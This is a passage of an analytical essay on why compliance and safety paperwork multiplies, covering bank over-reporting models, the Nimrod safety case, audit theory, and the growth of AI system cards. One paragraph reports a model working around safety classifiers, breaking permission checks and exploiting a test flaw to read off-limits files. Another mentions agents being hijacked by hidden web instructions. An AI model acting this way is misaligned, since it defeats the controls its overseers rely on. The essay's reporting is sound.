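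Hospitals and insurers are in a similar position when both use AI to argue over approvals and bills. Neither can safely send less paperwork while the other sends more, although both would save money if they could agree to cut back.

### Penalties for leaving something out

Banks have a different reason to file too many reports, since American regulators fine them only for failing to file. The economist Előd Takáts modeled the effects of this incentive mathematically in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006).

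In the model, a bank checks a transfer and gets a signal that it is either suspicious or not. The signal is sometimes wrong. The bank then decides whether to file a report. It can't convey how suspicious the transfer is, so the police see only whether a report exists. They investigate, and if they find laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering (far more than in reality, but it keeps the numbers round). The bank's check flags 80 of these, along with 180 of the 900 honest ones. If the bank reports only flagged transfers, the police get 260 reports, and 31% of them concern laundering. If it reports every transfer, they get 1,000 reports, and 10% concern laundering, the same rate they would expect from picking transfers at random.

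Whether the bank reports every transfer depends on the size of the fine and the cost of a report. Of the 740 transfers that were not flagged, 20 (2.7%) are laundering. If the police catch one in ten unreported cases, the bank has a 0.27% chance of being fined for each unflagged transfer it doesn't report. At $50 a report, reporting these transfers is cheaper only if the fine is above $18,500. At $5 a report, it is cheaper once the fine is above $1,850.

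The fine can't be too low either, or the bank won't bother to check transfers at all. If each check costs $10, the limits are as follows:

| Cost of a report | Lowest fine that makes the bank check | Highest fine before it reports everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $2,875 | $18,500 |
| $5 | about $1,413 | $1,850 |
| $2 | $1,315 | $740 |

With $2 reports, no fine works. Any fine large enough to make selective reporting better than not checking would also make the bank report everything. In general, Takáts shows that some fine can produce careful, selective reporting only if

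m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) ÷ (1 − δ)

where m is the cost of a check, c is the cost of a report, α is the share of transfers that are laundering, and δ is the probability that the signal is right. In the example, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.8, so a report must cost at least $3.70.

Takáts concluded that if software makes reports cheaper, banks may start reporting too much even if the fines don't change. He proposed lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report. Since the fee is meant to make banks selective rather than to raise revenue, regulators could return the money to the industry as a whole.

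American data from the period fit the model. Banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines increased, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999. But the September 11 attacks fall in the middle of this period, and they could have both made banks more cautious and changed prosecutors' priorities.

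Italian evidence is less favourable to the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action. The increase was not limited to the low-quality reports that critics had feared.

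Both findings can be right. In Takáts's model, stronger penalties improve reporting up to a point and then make it worse, and the Italian banks may have started below that point. Gara and colleagues' result also shows that enforcement can increase paperwork without any new tool.

### Could cheaper compliance invite more rules?

Chang argues that the rules themselves may change too. When a government proposes a new requirement, companies object that complying would cost too much. If AI does most of the work, that objection is weaker, so legislators and regulators may add requirements until people have as much to do as before.

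Chang draws on *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), an essay by the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects AI to bring the cost of compliance paperwork close to zero. Ohm's example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to write technical documentation, summarise their training data and keep records. Language models can help with all of these tasks. Ohm welcomes cheaper compliance because governments could then debate whether a rule is good instead of what it costs to follow. But Ohm also warns that laws might become too complex for people to understand once only machines have to deal with them.

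The claim that costs restrain regulators is plausible. The cost of Sarbanes-Oxley audits, for example, is a major argument for exempting more companies. It is much less clear that cheaper compliance has led to more rules. Chang's main precedent is the US Clean Air Act. Pollution controls became cheaper and better after 1970, and the 1990 amendments were far more complex than the original Act. But those amendments also added programmes on acid rain, toxic pollutants and the ozone layer, so Congress may have been dealing with more problems. The savings were also in the cost of cutting pollution, which Ohm explicitly separates from the cost of paperwork.

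More rules would not necessarily be bad. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that cheap compliance could ease the trade-off between reducing risks and allowing innovation. A government could then require a useful safeguard that was previously too expensive. Some costs would remain because, as Ohm points out, AI can't fully automate a rule that requires people to deal with one another, such as a review by a company's board or a public consultation.

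### Would the paperwork have grown anyway?

The growth in paperwork may have had little to do with the tools. Fraud increases, patients get older, and governments add requirements after scandals. Inflation pushes more cash transactions over a fixed reporting threshold. Companies may also buy software *because* their paperwork has grown, as many did after Sarbanes-Oxley. Software use and paperwork would then rise together even if the software created no extra paperwork.

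Corporate annual reports give this view some support. Takáts quotes earlier research in which the average annual filing by a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. That is about 4% a year, close to the 5% annual growth in clinical notes in Oregon. Word processors became standard in law offices only in the 1970s and 1980s, so they probably don't explain the whole increase, although we can't tell from two endpoints when most of it happened.

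The explanations make different predictions about where paperwork should grow and what would slow it down.

| Explanation | Paperwork should grow most where | It should slow down if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebound effect | Tools cut the cost of a record the most | Producing a record becomes expensive again |
| Rising standards | People can see and compare each other's work | People agree on a lower standard; removing the tool may not be enough |
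| Costs that fall on the reader | Writers and readers are different people, especially opponents | Writers have to pay for length |
| Penalties for omission | Regulators punish gaps but not excess | Fines fall, or reports carry a fee |
| Cheaper compliance invites rules | Regulators can point to low compliance costs | Costs stop falling, or other objections block new rules |
| Growth that would have happened anyway | Laws, fraud or caseloads are growing, with or without new tools | Those outside pressures ease |

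The clearest test would introduce a tool at randomly chosen times in different offices that all follow the same rules. If records grew only after the tool was introduced, the tool would be the cause. Researchers have run such trials with AI scribes, but they have mostly reported the time doctors saved. Also measuring the length of the notes and the time colleagues spent reading them would take little extra work.

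Researchers also need cases where the rules change but the tools do not. The Italian inspections and the 2021 billing-rule change are two examples, though the billing change left no comparison group. FinCEN's October 2025 guidance could be a third, especially if filings fall most at the banks that had filed most defensively.

Even with good tests, we may not be able to attribute a fixed share of the growth to each cause. American notes, for example, may have grown long only because the software and the billing incentive were both present. Removing either one could then have prevented most of the growth, and the two effects would add up to more than 100% of it.

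## Why can records multiply without improving control?

Extra paperwork can be worthwhile if it helps somebody catch a problem, but often it doesn't. Researchers who have asked why tend to start from the observation that organisations write many of their records to satisfy outsiders, and that an inaccurate record can do this just as well as an accurate one. A fire on a British military aircraft in 2006 exposed an unusually well-documented example.

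### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached the cross-feed duct, a very hot air pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

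The Ministry of Defence had already paid people to look for this kind of danger. Rules introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, a ministry team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

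*MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, compares the finished document with the aircraft:

| | In the safety case | On the aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire protection around the duct | A detection and suppression system | Neither existed there |
| When the duct was hot | Only while the engines were starting | Routinely in flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
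| Insulation on the hot pipes | Present | Missing in places and worn in others |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | One per million flying hours | About 30 a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 |

The leak rate should have looked wrong to anyone who compared it with the maintenance records. If it applied to the whole aircraft, the Nimrods would have needed 30 million flying hours to produce 30 leaks. That is more than 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night for a year. (If BAE meant the rate for each coupling separately, the gap is smaller, but the manual still calls the figure "far too optimistic".)

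The safety case also missed the most likely source of the fuel on XV230. During refuelling, fuel could escape through an overflow valve just in front of the compartment that held the duct, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in again. The air force knew from experience that fuel could escape this way, which required no part of the aircraft to malfunction.

The people who could have corrected these errors never saw them. BAE did not involve the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Anyone who flew the aircraft could have pointed out that the duct was in use throughout the flight. But the complete document was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

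BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the risk of a fire from the duct. According to the review's executive summary, which *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, BAE deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved them without reading any of them. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team later rated the fire risk "tolerable".

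Haddon-Cave thought all of this happened because everyone involved assumed that Nimrods were "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and so treated the safety case as a form to fill in. The ministry was also being repeatedly reorganised, and its Defence Logistics Organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years.

The safety case may have been worse than no document, because an engineer worried about a fire near the duct would have found a reassuring reference to a suppression system and might have stopped looking.

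It is less clear how much the document's length mattered. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general were too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and give the reports a "thud factor", and that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. But a five-page safety case with the same four errors would have been just as false, although its open hazards would have been harder to overlook. This example shows that an expensive record can provide false reassurance, but it is weaker evidence that length was the reason.

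### Records for an outside audience

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered a general explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Schools, hospitals and companies depend on outsiders who can't easily judge their work. Outsiders therefore look for things that sensible organisations are expected to have, such as certified teachers, a safety department or an economic analysis. Having these brings an organisation money and trust, and going without them looks negligent. An economic analysis can make a company's plans look sound to investors even if nobody reads or believes it.

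These expected structures often fit the work badly, since a rule meant for every school will suit some better than others. A head teacher could ignore the rule and lose the approval that comes with it, or follow it strictly and disrupt the teaching. It is usually easier to adopt the rule on paper and let the teachers carry on as before. This decoupling lasts because it serves everyone inside the organisation. It also gives managers a reason to supervise less closely, because an inspection would expose the gap between rule and practice. On this theory, an organisation can therefore lose internal control even as it adds formal procedures.

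The Nimrod case only partly fits Meyer and Rowan's theory. It fits in that the ministry got the safety case it needed and the aircraft kept flying unchanged. But Meyer and Rowan describe people who keep paperwork separate from the work to protect the work, whereas most of those responsible for the Nimrod seem to have believed the paperwork was right.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, extended the idea to legal rules. American civil-rights law banned discrimination at work but was vague about what employers had to do. Many responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Edelman found that judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. This is known as symbolic compliance. It makes decoupling harder to correct, because courts that were supposed to check whether the records matched what employers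 did begin to judge employers by the records instead.

### Checking the procedure instead of the work

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's system of control instead of the work itself. Audits may therefore miss differences between records and practice.

An auditor who has to find out whether nurses at a hospital wash their hands can check that each ward has a hygiene policy, that the staff signed the training register and that managers hold a monthly review. A ward could pass all three checks even if half its nurses don't wash their hands. The auditor would learn more by watching a ward for an afternoon, but that takes longer, and the results from 50 wards would be hard to compare. Hospitals also learn which records she asks for and produce more of them.

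After a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave, who quoted this evidence, found the same weakness in audits of military safety cases.

In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power also argues that people who regularly have to leave an audit trail come to see their work in terms of what an auditor could check, so they keep producing such records and extend them to new tasks. If that is right, audit trails can multiply even when no regulator asks for more.

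Critics have objected that Power's original account relied too much on Britain, chose examples where auditing had already taken over, and lacked a mechanism. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) presents the 2021 model as the beginning of an answer. The objection about the choice of examples is the most serious, and it applies to Nimrod too. Investigators write 500-page reports when an aircraft crashes, but not when a safety case leads an engineer to move a fuel pipe. These examples therefore show how records fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

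Safety researchers have made a similar distinction within companies. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the prevention of injuries. They argue that safety work is "primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior", though it may also prevent some injuries.

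They divide safety work into four kinds, which *Smoke Screen Safety*, a hostile blog post, lists with definitions. In a warehouse with forklift trucks, they might look like this:

| Kind of safety work | What it is for | In the warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social | Affirming that safety matters | A manager opens each meeting with a safety story |
| Demonstrated | Proving safety to outsiders | The firm sends its accident figures to a client |
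| Administrative | Setting and following rules | Drivers sign a checklist before each shift |
| Physical | Changing the workplace | Builders put a barrier between trucks and pedestrians |

The barrier protects a pedestrian even if nobody believes in it, but the other three prevent an injury only if they change what someone does. Those three also produce most of the records, and they are the kinds that software makes easier.

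Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied safety professionals at work and found they concentrated on those three. Changing the physical workplace was harder for them, partly because line managers' goals took priority over their advice. Many could not say what a given task was meant to achieve. This suggests that companies accumulate safety paperwork partly because a safety officer can write a new checklist without asking anyone, but needs a budget and a manager's consent to build a barrier.

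### When writing no longer takes effort

Outsiders could once learn something from a document's existence, even if nobody read it, because writing it took effort. Economists call this a costly signal.

Suppose 100 firms each consider a licence worth three weeks of staff time. Fifty have already analysed their risks, so they can write a convincing safety plan in one week. The other 50 would need five weeks because they would have to do the analysis first. Only the first 50 apply. The regulator can therefore tell that any firm submitting a plan has analysed its risks, without checking the plan's claims. Then AI lets any firm produce a convincing plan in a day. All 100 apply, and the chance that a plan comes from a firm that did the analysis falls from 100% to 50%, the same as for a firm picked at random.

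The plan worked as a signal because it took careful firms less than three weeks to produce and careless firms more. AI stops this from working by letting both produce it in under three weeks. If the regulator also asked for something that still takes careless firms five weeks, such as results from real tests, the signal would still work.

Job applications provide a test of this argument. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, where some workers were given access to an AI tool for writing cover letters. They compared those workers with others before and after the tool became available. Access to the tool led workers to send letters that matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback from the employer immediately fell by 52%. It fell more among experienced employers,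 who presumably realised sooner that a good letter had become easy to write. Employers began to rely more on workers' job histories.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the same site to estimate how hiring changes when letters no longer work as a signal. The most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model of the market, not direct observation, so they are less certain than the fall in the correlation.

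The two studies are good evidence that readers can lose information when writing gets easier, even though every letter looks better. They also show that readers adapt. Whether a regulator could do the same depends on having something like a job history to check, which may not exist for a new kind of technology.

The comparison with safety documents is imperfect, partly because effort was never a reliable sign of thought. The Nimrod safety case took years, and its readers were wrong to be reassured by that. After the crash, consultancy fees for a second safety case came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, but the size of the fees isn't evidence of careful thought either.

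The other reason is that people may think less about a risk when software writes about it for them. This makes AI-drafted writing more worrying for safety than for hiring, since a freelancer who lets AI write her cover letter is no worse at her job. Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, said that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk". An engineer who has to explain in her own words how fuel could reach a hot pipe may notice the overflow valve while she does so. If software drafts the explanation, she may not think the problem through, and the reader loses evidence that anyone did. How often this happens is an open question, since neither of the Freelancer.com studies measured anything like it.

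### A model of proxy compliance

None of these theories predicts how far a company will go beyond the paperwork. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model that does. It has two players, a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer that uses it, for example a software company and a bank. A regulator sets the rules and the penalties in advance. The players move in this order:

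1. The vendor chooses how easy the system is for others to check ("auditability") and how much work to put into preventing harm ("mitigation").
2. The deployer sees both choices and decides whether to adopt the system and how closely to monitor it. Once the system is part of its business, switching to another vendor is expensive.
3. Harm either happens or doesn't. If it happens and leaves usable evidence, the regulator penalises the vendor.

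In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, most quantities equal 1, which leaves three simple relationships:

- chance of harm = 0.6 − mitigation (never below zero)
- chance of evidence = 1 − exp(−auditability − monitoring)
- expected penalty = chance of harm × (chance of evidence + strength of independent audits)

Auditability, mitigation and monitoring each cost half their square, so every additional unit costs more than the last.

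The deployer buys only if auditability reaches a required level, here 0.2, and the vendor provides exactly that much. Going higher would cost the vendor money, and the deployer wouldn't pay more for a system that is easier to check. It would also make any harm more likely to leave evidence. The deployer would respond by monitoring a little less, but not enough to cancel the added risk of a penalty.

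The vendor also does too little mitigation. If society bears the full cost of any harm, it would want the vendor to raise mitigation to 0.6, where no risk remains. But without independent audits, the vendor pays a penalty only when there is evidence, which is about one time in five when the deployer is locked in. Preventing harm is therefore worth about a fifth as much to the vendor as to society, or slightly more because a safer system also gives the deployer less reason to monitor. As a result, the vendor stops at 0.23. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance" because the vendor meets the visible requirement in full but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

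Switching costs make the problem worse. The deployer benefits from evidence only if it can demand compensation or credibly threaten to leave. In the model, a switching cost of 1 reduces this leverage to half its full value, and a switching cost of 9 reduces it to a tenth. A bank that can't leave has little reason to spend money on finding faults.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audits | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
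| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locked-in deployer | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Auditability is 0.2 in all three settings. Someone who checked only whether the vendor met the requirement could not tell the setting with a 37% chance of harm from the one with no chance of harm.

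Burnat and Davidson's model also implies, though they don't say so, that cheaper paperwork alone would not reduce the chance of harm. The vendor's cost of providing auditability does not appear in the formula for mitigation, so if AI reduced that cost to zero, the vendor would save money and the chance of harm would still be 37%. It would fall if the regulator responded by requiring more auditability. Solving the equations for a locked-in deployer with a required level of 0.6 instead of 0.2 gives a 14% chance of harm. But auditability here means access that makes evidence more likely, so a longer report that reveals nothing new would not count.

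### Which results depend on the assumptions?

The vendor stops at the required level largely because the model includes no reward for exceeding it. In reality, some customers might pay more for a system they can check, and a vendor might want a reputation for openness. Burnat and Davidson leave out competition between vendors and repeated dealings, both of which could push a vendor above the minimum. Competition could also have the opposite effect if vendors compete on how impressive their documents look.

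The shortfall in mitigation depends on the size of the penalty, and weak detection leads to proxy compliance only if penalties don't rise to make up for it. In the example, the penalty equals the harm, but the vendor usually escapes it. If the regulator made the penalty about 3.3 times as large, the vendor would eliminate the harm even with no monitoring and no independent audits. Governments can't always do this, since a company can go bankrupt or a court can refuse to impose a fine far above the damage.

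The zero in the last row is the least robust result. It requires a technology whose risk the vendor can remove completely at a reasonable cost, which may not exist. The setting combines two reforms, but the zero comes entirely from the audits. Burnat and Davidson's formula puts the necessary audit strength at about 0.42, which is enough at any switching cost, and the example uses 1. With an audit strength of 0.2 and a locked-in deployer, the equations give about a 19% chance of harm, which is still lower than with easier switching and no audits.

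Burnat and Davidson describe their model's numbers as "illustrative rather than calibrated", and no one has yet tested the model against data. Its more general results should hold under a wider range of assumptions. Harm falls when evidence reaches the regulator without passing through the vendor, whether through independent audits or mandatory incident reports, and liability for the harm itself has a similar effect. Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can add to the problem because an auditor and the company it audits may share an interest in looking rigorous. In the model, such an audit has a strength close to zero, regardless of its legal label.

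### How formal records can still improve control

Haddon-Cave wanted the military to keep writing safety cases. He called them "invaluable" when people use them properly, and found that a careful one would have prevented the loss of XV230. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe. He also said they should be short and easy to understand, and that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft should play a major role in writing them.

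The Military Aviation Authority kept the name "safety case" but adopted some of the substance. Its manual makes the people responsible for operating an aircraft the owners of its safety case and expects them to report on it every year. It also devotes a chapter to the errors in the Nimrod's safety case. The manual is itself a formal record, so it doesn't show whether squadrons follow it.

Formal records can also change an organisation gradually. A company may hire a safety officer only to please a client, but the officer might take the job seriously, and a written policy gives her something to quote when a manager wants to skip a test. Edelman recognised that equal-opportunity offices could achieve real change as well as make employers look compliant. The controls that companies built under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may have started as a requirement and become a habit. To find out, researchers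 would have to follow the same organisations for years and measure the work as well as the records.

Power, who is most closely associated with criticism of auditing, also says auditing does not inherently undermine what an organisation values and may even enhance it.

The strongest argument for keeping a neglected record is that somebody may need it later. Most of the wreckage of XV230 disappeared before investigators could study it, because enemy forces were nearby, but the safety case survived. BAE had given the fire risk from the duct a number, H73, and marked it "open", so Haddon-Cave could show that the company had listed the danger and left it unresolved. He singled out ten people for serious criticism, including two senior officials who had overseen the cuts. His findings came too late for the crew, but they led to an independent regulator for military aviation.

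Anthropic's stored test transcripts were useful in the same way once the company searched them. Both records contained specific facts that somebody could check. An entry that identifies a hazard and gives its status is far more useful to an investigator than a paragraph about how seriously a company takes safety.

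## How fast is AI safety documentation growing, and how much of it is written by AI?

Anthropic's system cards grew from 43 pages in February 2025 to 319 in June 2026, then shrank to 212 in September. Most of the growth came from new topics. Very little is known about how much of the text AI drafted, but software can already turn engineering data into compliance documents with hardly any human writing.

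### Seven times longer, then a third shorter

The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* was fairly short. Anthropic's card for its next models, published three months later, was almost three times as long. The longest card in the table covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its page count comes from Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

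| Models covered | Date | Pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 123 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 (reported) |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 |

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. From February 2025 to September 2026, document length doubled about every eight months. Starting from May 2025, it doubled about every 20 months. Even at the slower rate, the documents grew much faster than the clinical notes in Oregon, which took nine years to grow by 60%. But five documents are too few to establish a trend, especially when the last one is a third shorter than the one before.

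The cards have also become more frequent. Anthropic published six in 2025, counting an addendum for Opus 4.1, and at least twelve in the first eleven months of 2026. The latest covers the models announced on November 9 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This card is 319 pages long and appeared 12 days after the one for Opus 4.8. At the lift firm supervisor's speed of three minutes a page, it would take about 16 hours to read.

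One company's cards can't show how fast documentation is growing across the industry. Page counts are also a poor way to compare developers, because each developer divides its material among documents differently. Google, for example, has published short model cards alongside separate reports on severe risks, while Anthropic puts most test results in the system card and the overall argument in a risk report. A fair comparison would add up everything each company published about a model.

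### What filled the added pages

The tables of contents show roughly how many pages each topic received. In the table below, "alignment" covers tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including whether it cheats on tasks. "Model welfare" covers the model's apparent preferences and distress, which may matter morally.

| Topic | February 2025 | May 2025 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
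| Catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks | 19 | 37 | 45 |
| Everyday misuse and the safety of AI agents | 8 | 11 | 31 |
| Alignment | 8 | 43 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 0 | 22 | 27 |
| Capabilities, such as coding and mathematics | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Summary, contents, introduction, appendices | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 212 |

Alignment and welfare account for 57 of the 80 pages added between February and May 2025. Of the 89 pages added after that, 40 cover how well the model performs at coding, science, office work and other tasks. Those pages help customers choose a model and give some idea of what it could do if misused, but most are not safety documentation in the usual sense. Excluding them, the card grew by about 40% between May 2025 and September 2026, instead of 72%.

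Cards have grown longer partly because newer models can do more, so there is more to test. An AI agent that browses the web can come across a page with hidden instructions to steal its user's data, a danger that barely exists for a chatbot that only answers questions. The section on agents grew from three pages to 13 between May 2025 and September 2026, with separate tests for coding, web browsing and operating a computer.

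Some of the space also goes to bad news. In the September card, Anthropic disclosed that while staff were using Mythos 5.1, the model had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An outside tester had also seen it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read off-limits files. The company raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". A shorter card could easily have left out the two incidents.

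However, more capable models don't always have longer cards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 outperformed their predecessors on most tests, yet their card was 107 pages shorter. Anthropic may have needed more room in the June card to introduce a new class of model and its safeguards, or its staff may have edited the later card more heavily.

The growing number of cards has more to do with how often the company releases models. Anthropic stated that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier, but it still repeated its risk tests and published another card. An earlier version of its policy had limited this repetition. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that the policy required new catastrophic-risk tests only if a model was "notably more capable" in risky areas (the equivalent of four times the computing power) or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition,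 but the company ran some automated tests anyway, so the rule limited required documentation more than voluntary documentation.

Some text carries over from card to card, as it does in clinical notes. A paragraph about contractors who help train and test the models is nearly identical in the May 2025 and September 2026 cards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the November card's section on model training and earlier versions. But the September card's whole introduction took up only three pages, so repetition there hardly matters. It matters more how much of the alignment and risk sections is new, which anyone could measure by comparing each card with the previous one, as Rule and colleagues did with clinical notes.

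Running the same test on every model can show whether a problem is getting worse, but repetition also makes new information harder to find. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, only briefly covers material that had changed little since the previous three cards, and skips various other things because the document was 319 pages long.

Within a day, one reader, Jonathon Ready, drew attention to an important passage in that card. It described a new safeguard that made Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, and users couldn't see when this happened. Willison published a longer excerpt on June 10, and Anthropic revised the description of the safeguard on June 11. The attention may have prompted the revision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. At least in this case, a very long public document was more useful than a short one without the passage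 would have been.

Anthropic (2026) publishes short summaries of the cards on its Transparency Hub. Most people have less to read as a result, but staff have another document to keep accurate. The full cards need corrections too. A day after publishing the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to the new model that actually came from an older one.

### What the law requires

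The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on records for "high-risk" systems. According to *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026), these systems include AI used in hiring, credit assessment, biometric identification and critical infrastructure.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to write technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose, how the provider built and trained it, signed and dated test reports, human oversight arrangements, and a plan for monitoring the system once customers are using it. Article 12 also requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, partly so that people can identify situations in which it became dangerous.

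Technical documentation grows mainly when the provider changes the system, while logs grow whenever anyone uses it. For example, an employer that receives 2,000 job applications a month and ranks them with software that logs five events per application would have 60,000 log entries after six months. The Act generally requires companies to keep logs for at least that long.

The high-risk duties have not caused much growth yet because they don't apply until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to those dates. Some companies are probably preparing documents early, but any surge in mandatory logs would come later.

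Other rules already apply to developers of frontier models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU has separate duties for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. Anthropic maintains another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the Californian law and the European code.

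The law does not explain the first big jump in the length of system cards. Anthropic's card nearly tripled in May 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August and California's law in January 2026. Neither the EU nor California requires a welfare assessment or 40 pages on capabilities. Legal duties may have more influence from now on, because a company can't easily drop a required topic from its next report.

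SB 53 avoids one problem with American bank reporting, where regulators punish missing reports much more than useless ones. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so developers have a legal reason to be accurate as well as complete, but they still face no penalty for writing too much.

### Audit documents as a by-product

Engineers traditionally write compliance documents after they have finished the work, from memory and scattered files. Newer tools generate the documents while the work is going on. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Agile V*, describe a system in which several AI agents build software and document it at the same time:

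1. An engineer explains what the software should do. One agent turns this into numbered requirements, another checks that they are feasible, and a person approves them.
2. One agent writes the code. A separate agent writes the tests from the requirements alone, so that it can't simply design tests around whatever the code happens to do.
3. Another agent runs the tests, and yet another records why the team made each design decision. A person then decides whether to release the software.

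Koch and Wellbrock had AI agents produce six kinds of audit document for a program of about 500 lines that controls electronic test equipment: a list of requirements, a table linking each requirement to its tests, a test log, a record of the reasons for decisions, a risk register and a validation summary. The engineer typed only six prompts in each of two rounds of work. If writing the risk register had taken a day, a team might have decided that a 500-line program didn't need one.

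Koch and Wellbrock tested their own framework on a single small project and estimate that the agents cut its cost by a factor of 10 to 50, with 25 as the central figure. They estimate that a traditional team would have needed 104 hours, 24 of them for compliance documents, at a total cost of $15,600. That cost comes from a standard formula, since no traditional team did the work. One round with the agents took four hours of an engineer's time and cost about $600, but the project needed two rounds, which lowers the reduction to a factor of about 13.

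Koch and Wellbrock judged the documents by whether all six were present and complete. No outside auditor tried to use them to find a fault, and Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that the documents might not satisfy a particular auditor. Records made during the work could well be better than ones that engineers reconstruct weeks later, when they have forgotten why they rejected an alternative, but the experiment didn't test this.

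The pass rate shows how such documents can reassure readers too much. After the first round, the software met 100% of its requirements, but the tests did not cover how it handled invalid input, among other things. In the second round, which also changed much of the code, the checking agent found ten problems, six of them major. The agents fixed the major ones and expanded the set to 54 tests, all of which the program then passed. The validation summary could truthfully report complete success after both rounds, although the first result meant much less.

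### A report that contains only the checks that passed

Bandara and colleagues propose AI Trust OS for companies that use many AI systems and have to prove that they control them. Collecting the evidence for a security audit by hand typically takes more than 100 hours, and some of it is out of date by the time the auditor reads it. In AI Trust OS, automated probes continuously check the systems' settings. Each probe has temporary read-only access, which excludes source code, prompts and customers' data. A language model then turns the results into a report for directors, customers or auditors.

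The software also searches monitoring data for AI systems that employees have set up without telling the compliance department. This could improve control, because a department that relies on people filling in forms will miss those systems.

The language model writes the report only from checks that passed. A model that receives only confirmed results is less likely to invent a safeguard or reveal confidential data, but this also keeps bad news out of the report.

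Suppose a company runs 40 checks, of which 34 pass, four fail and two never run because of a broken connection. A customer who receives only the written report would learn the following:

| Fact | Would the reader learn it? |
| --- | --- |
| 34 checks passed | Yes |
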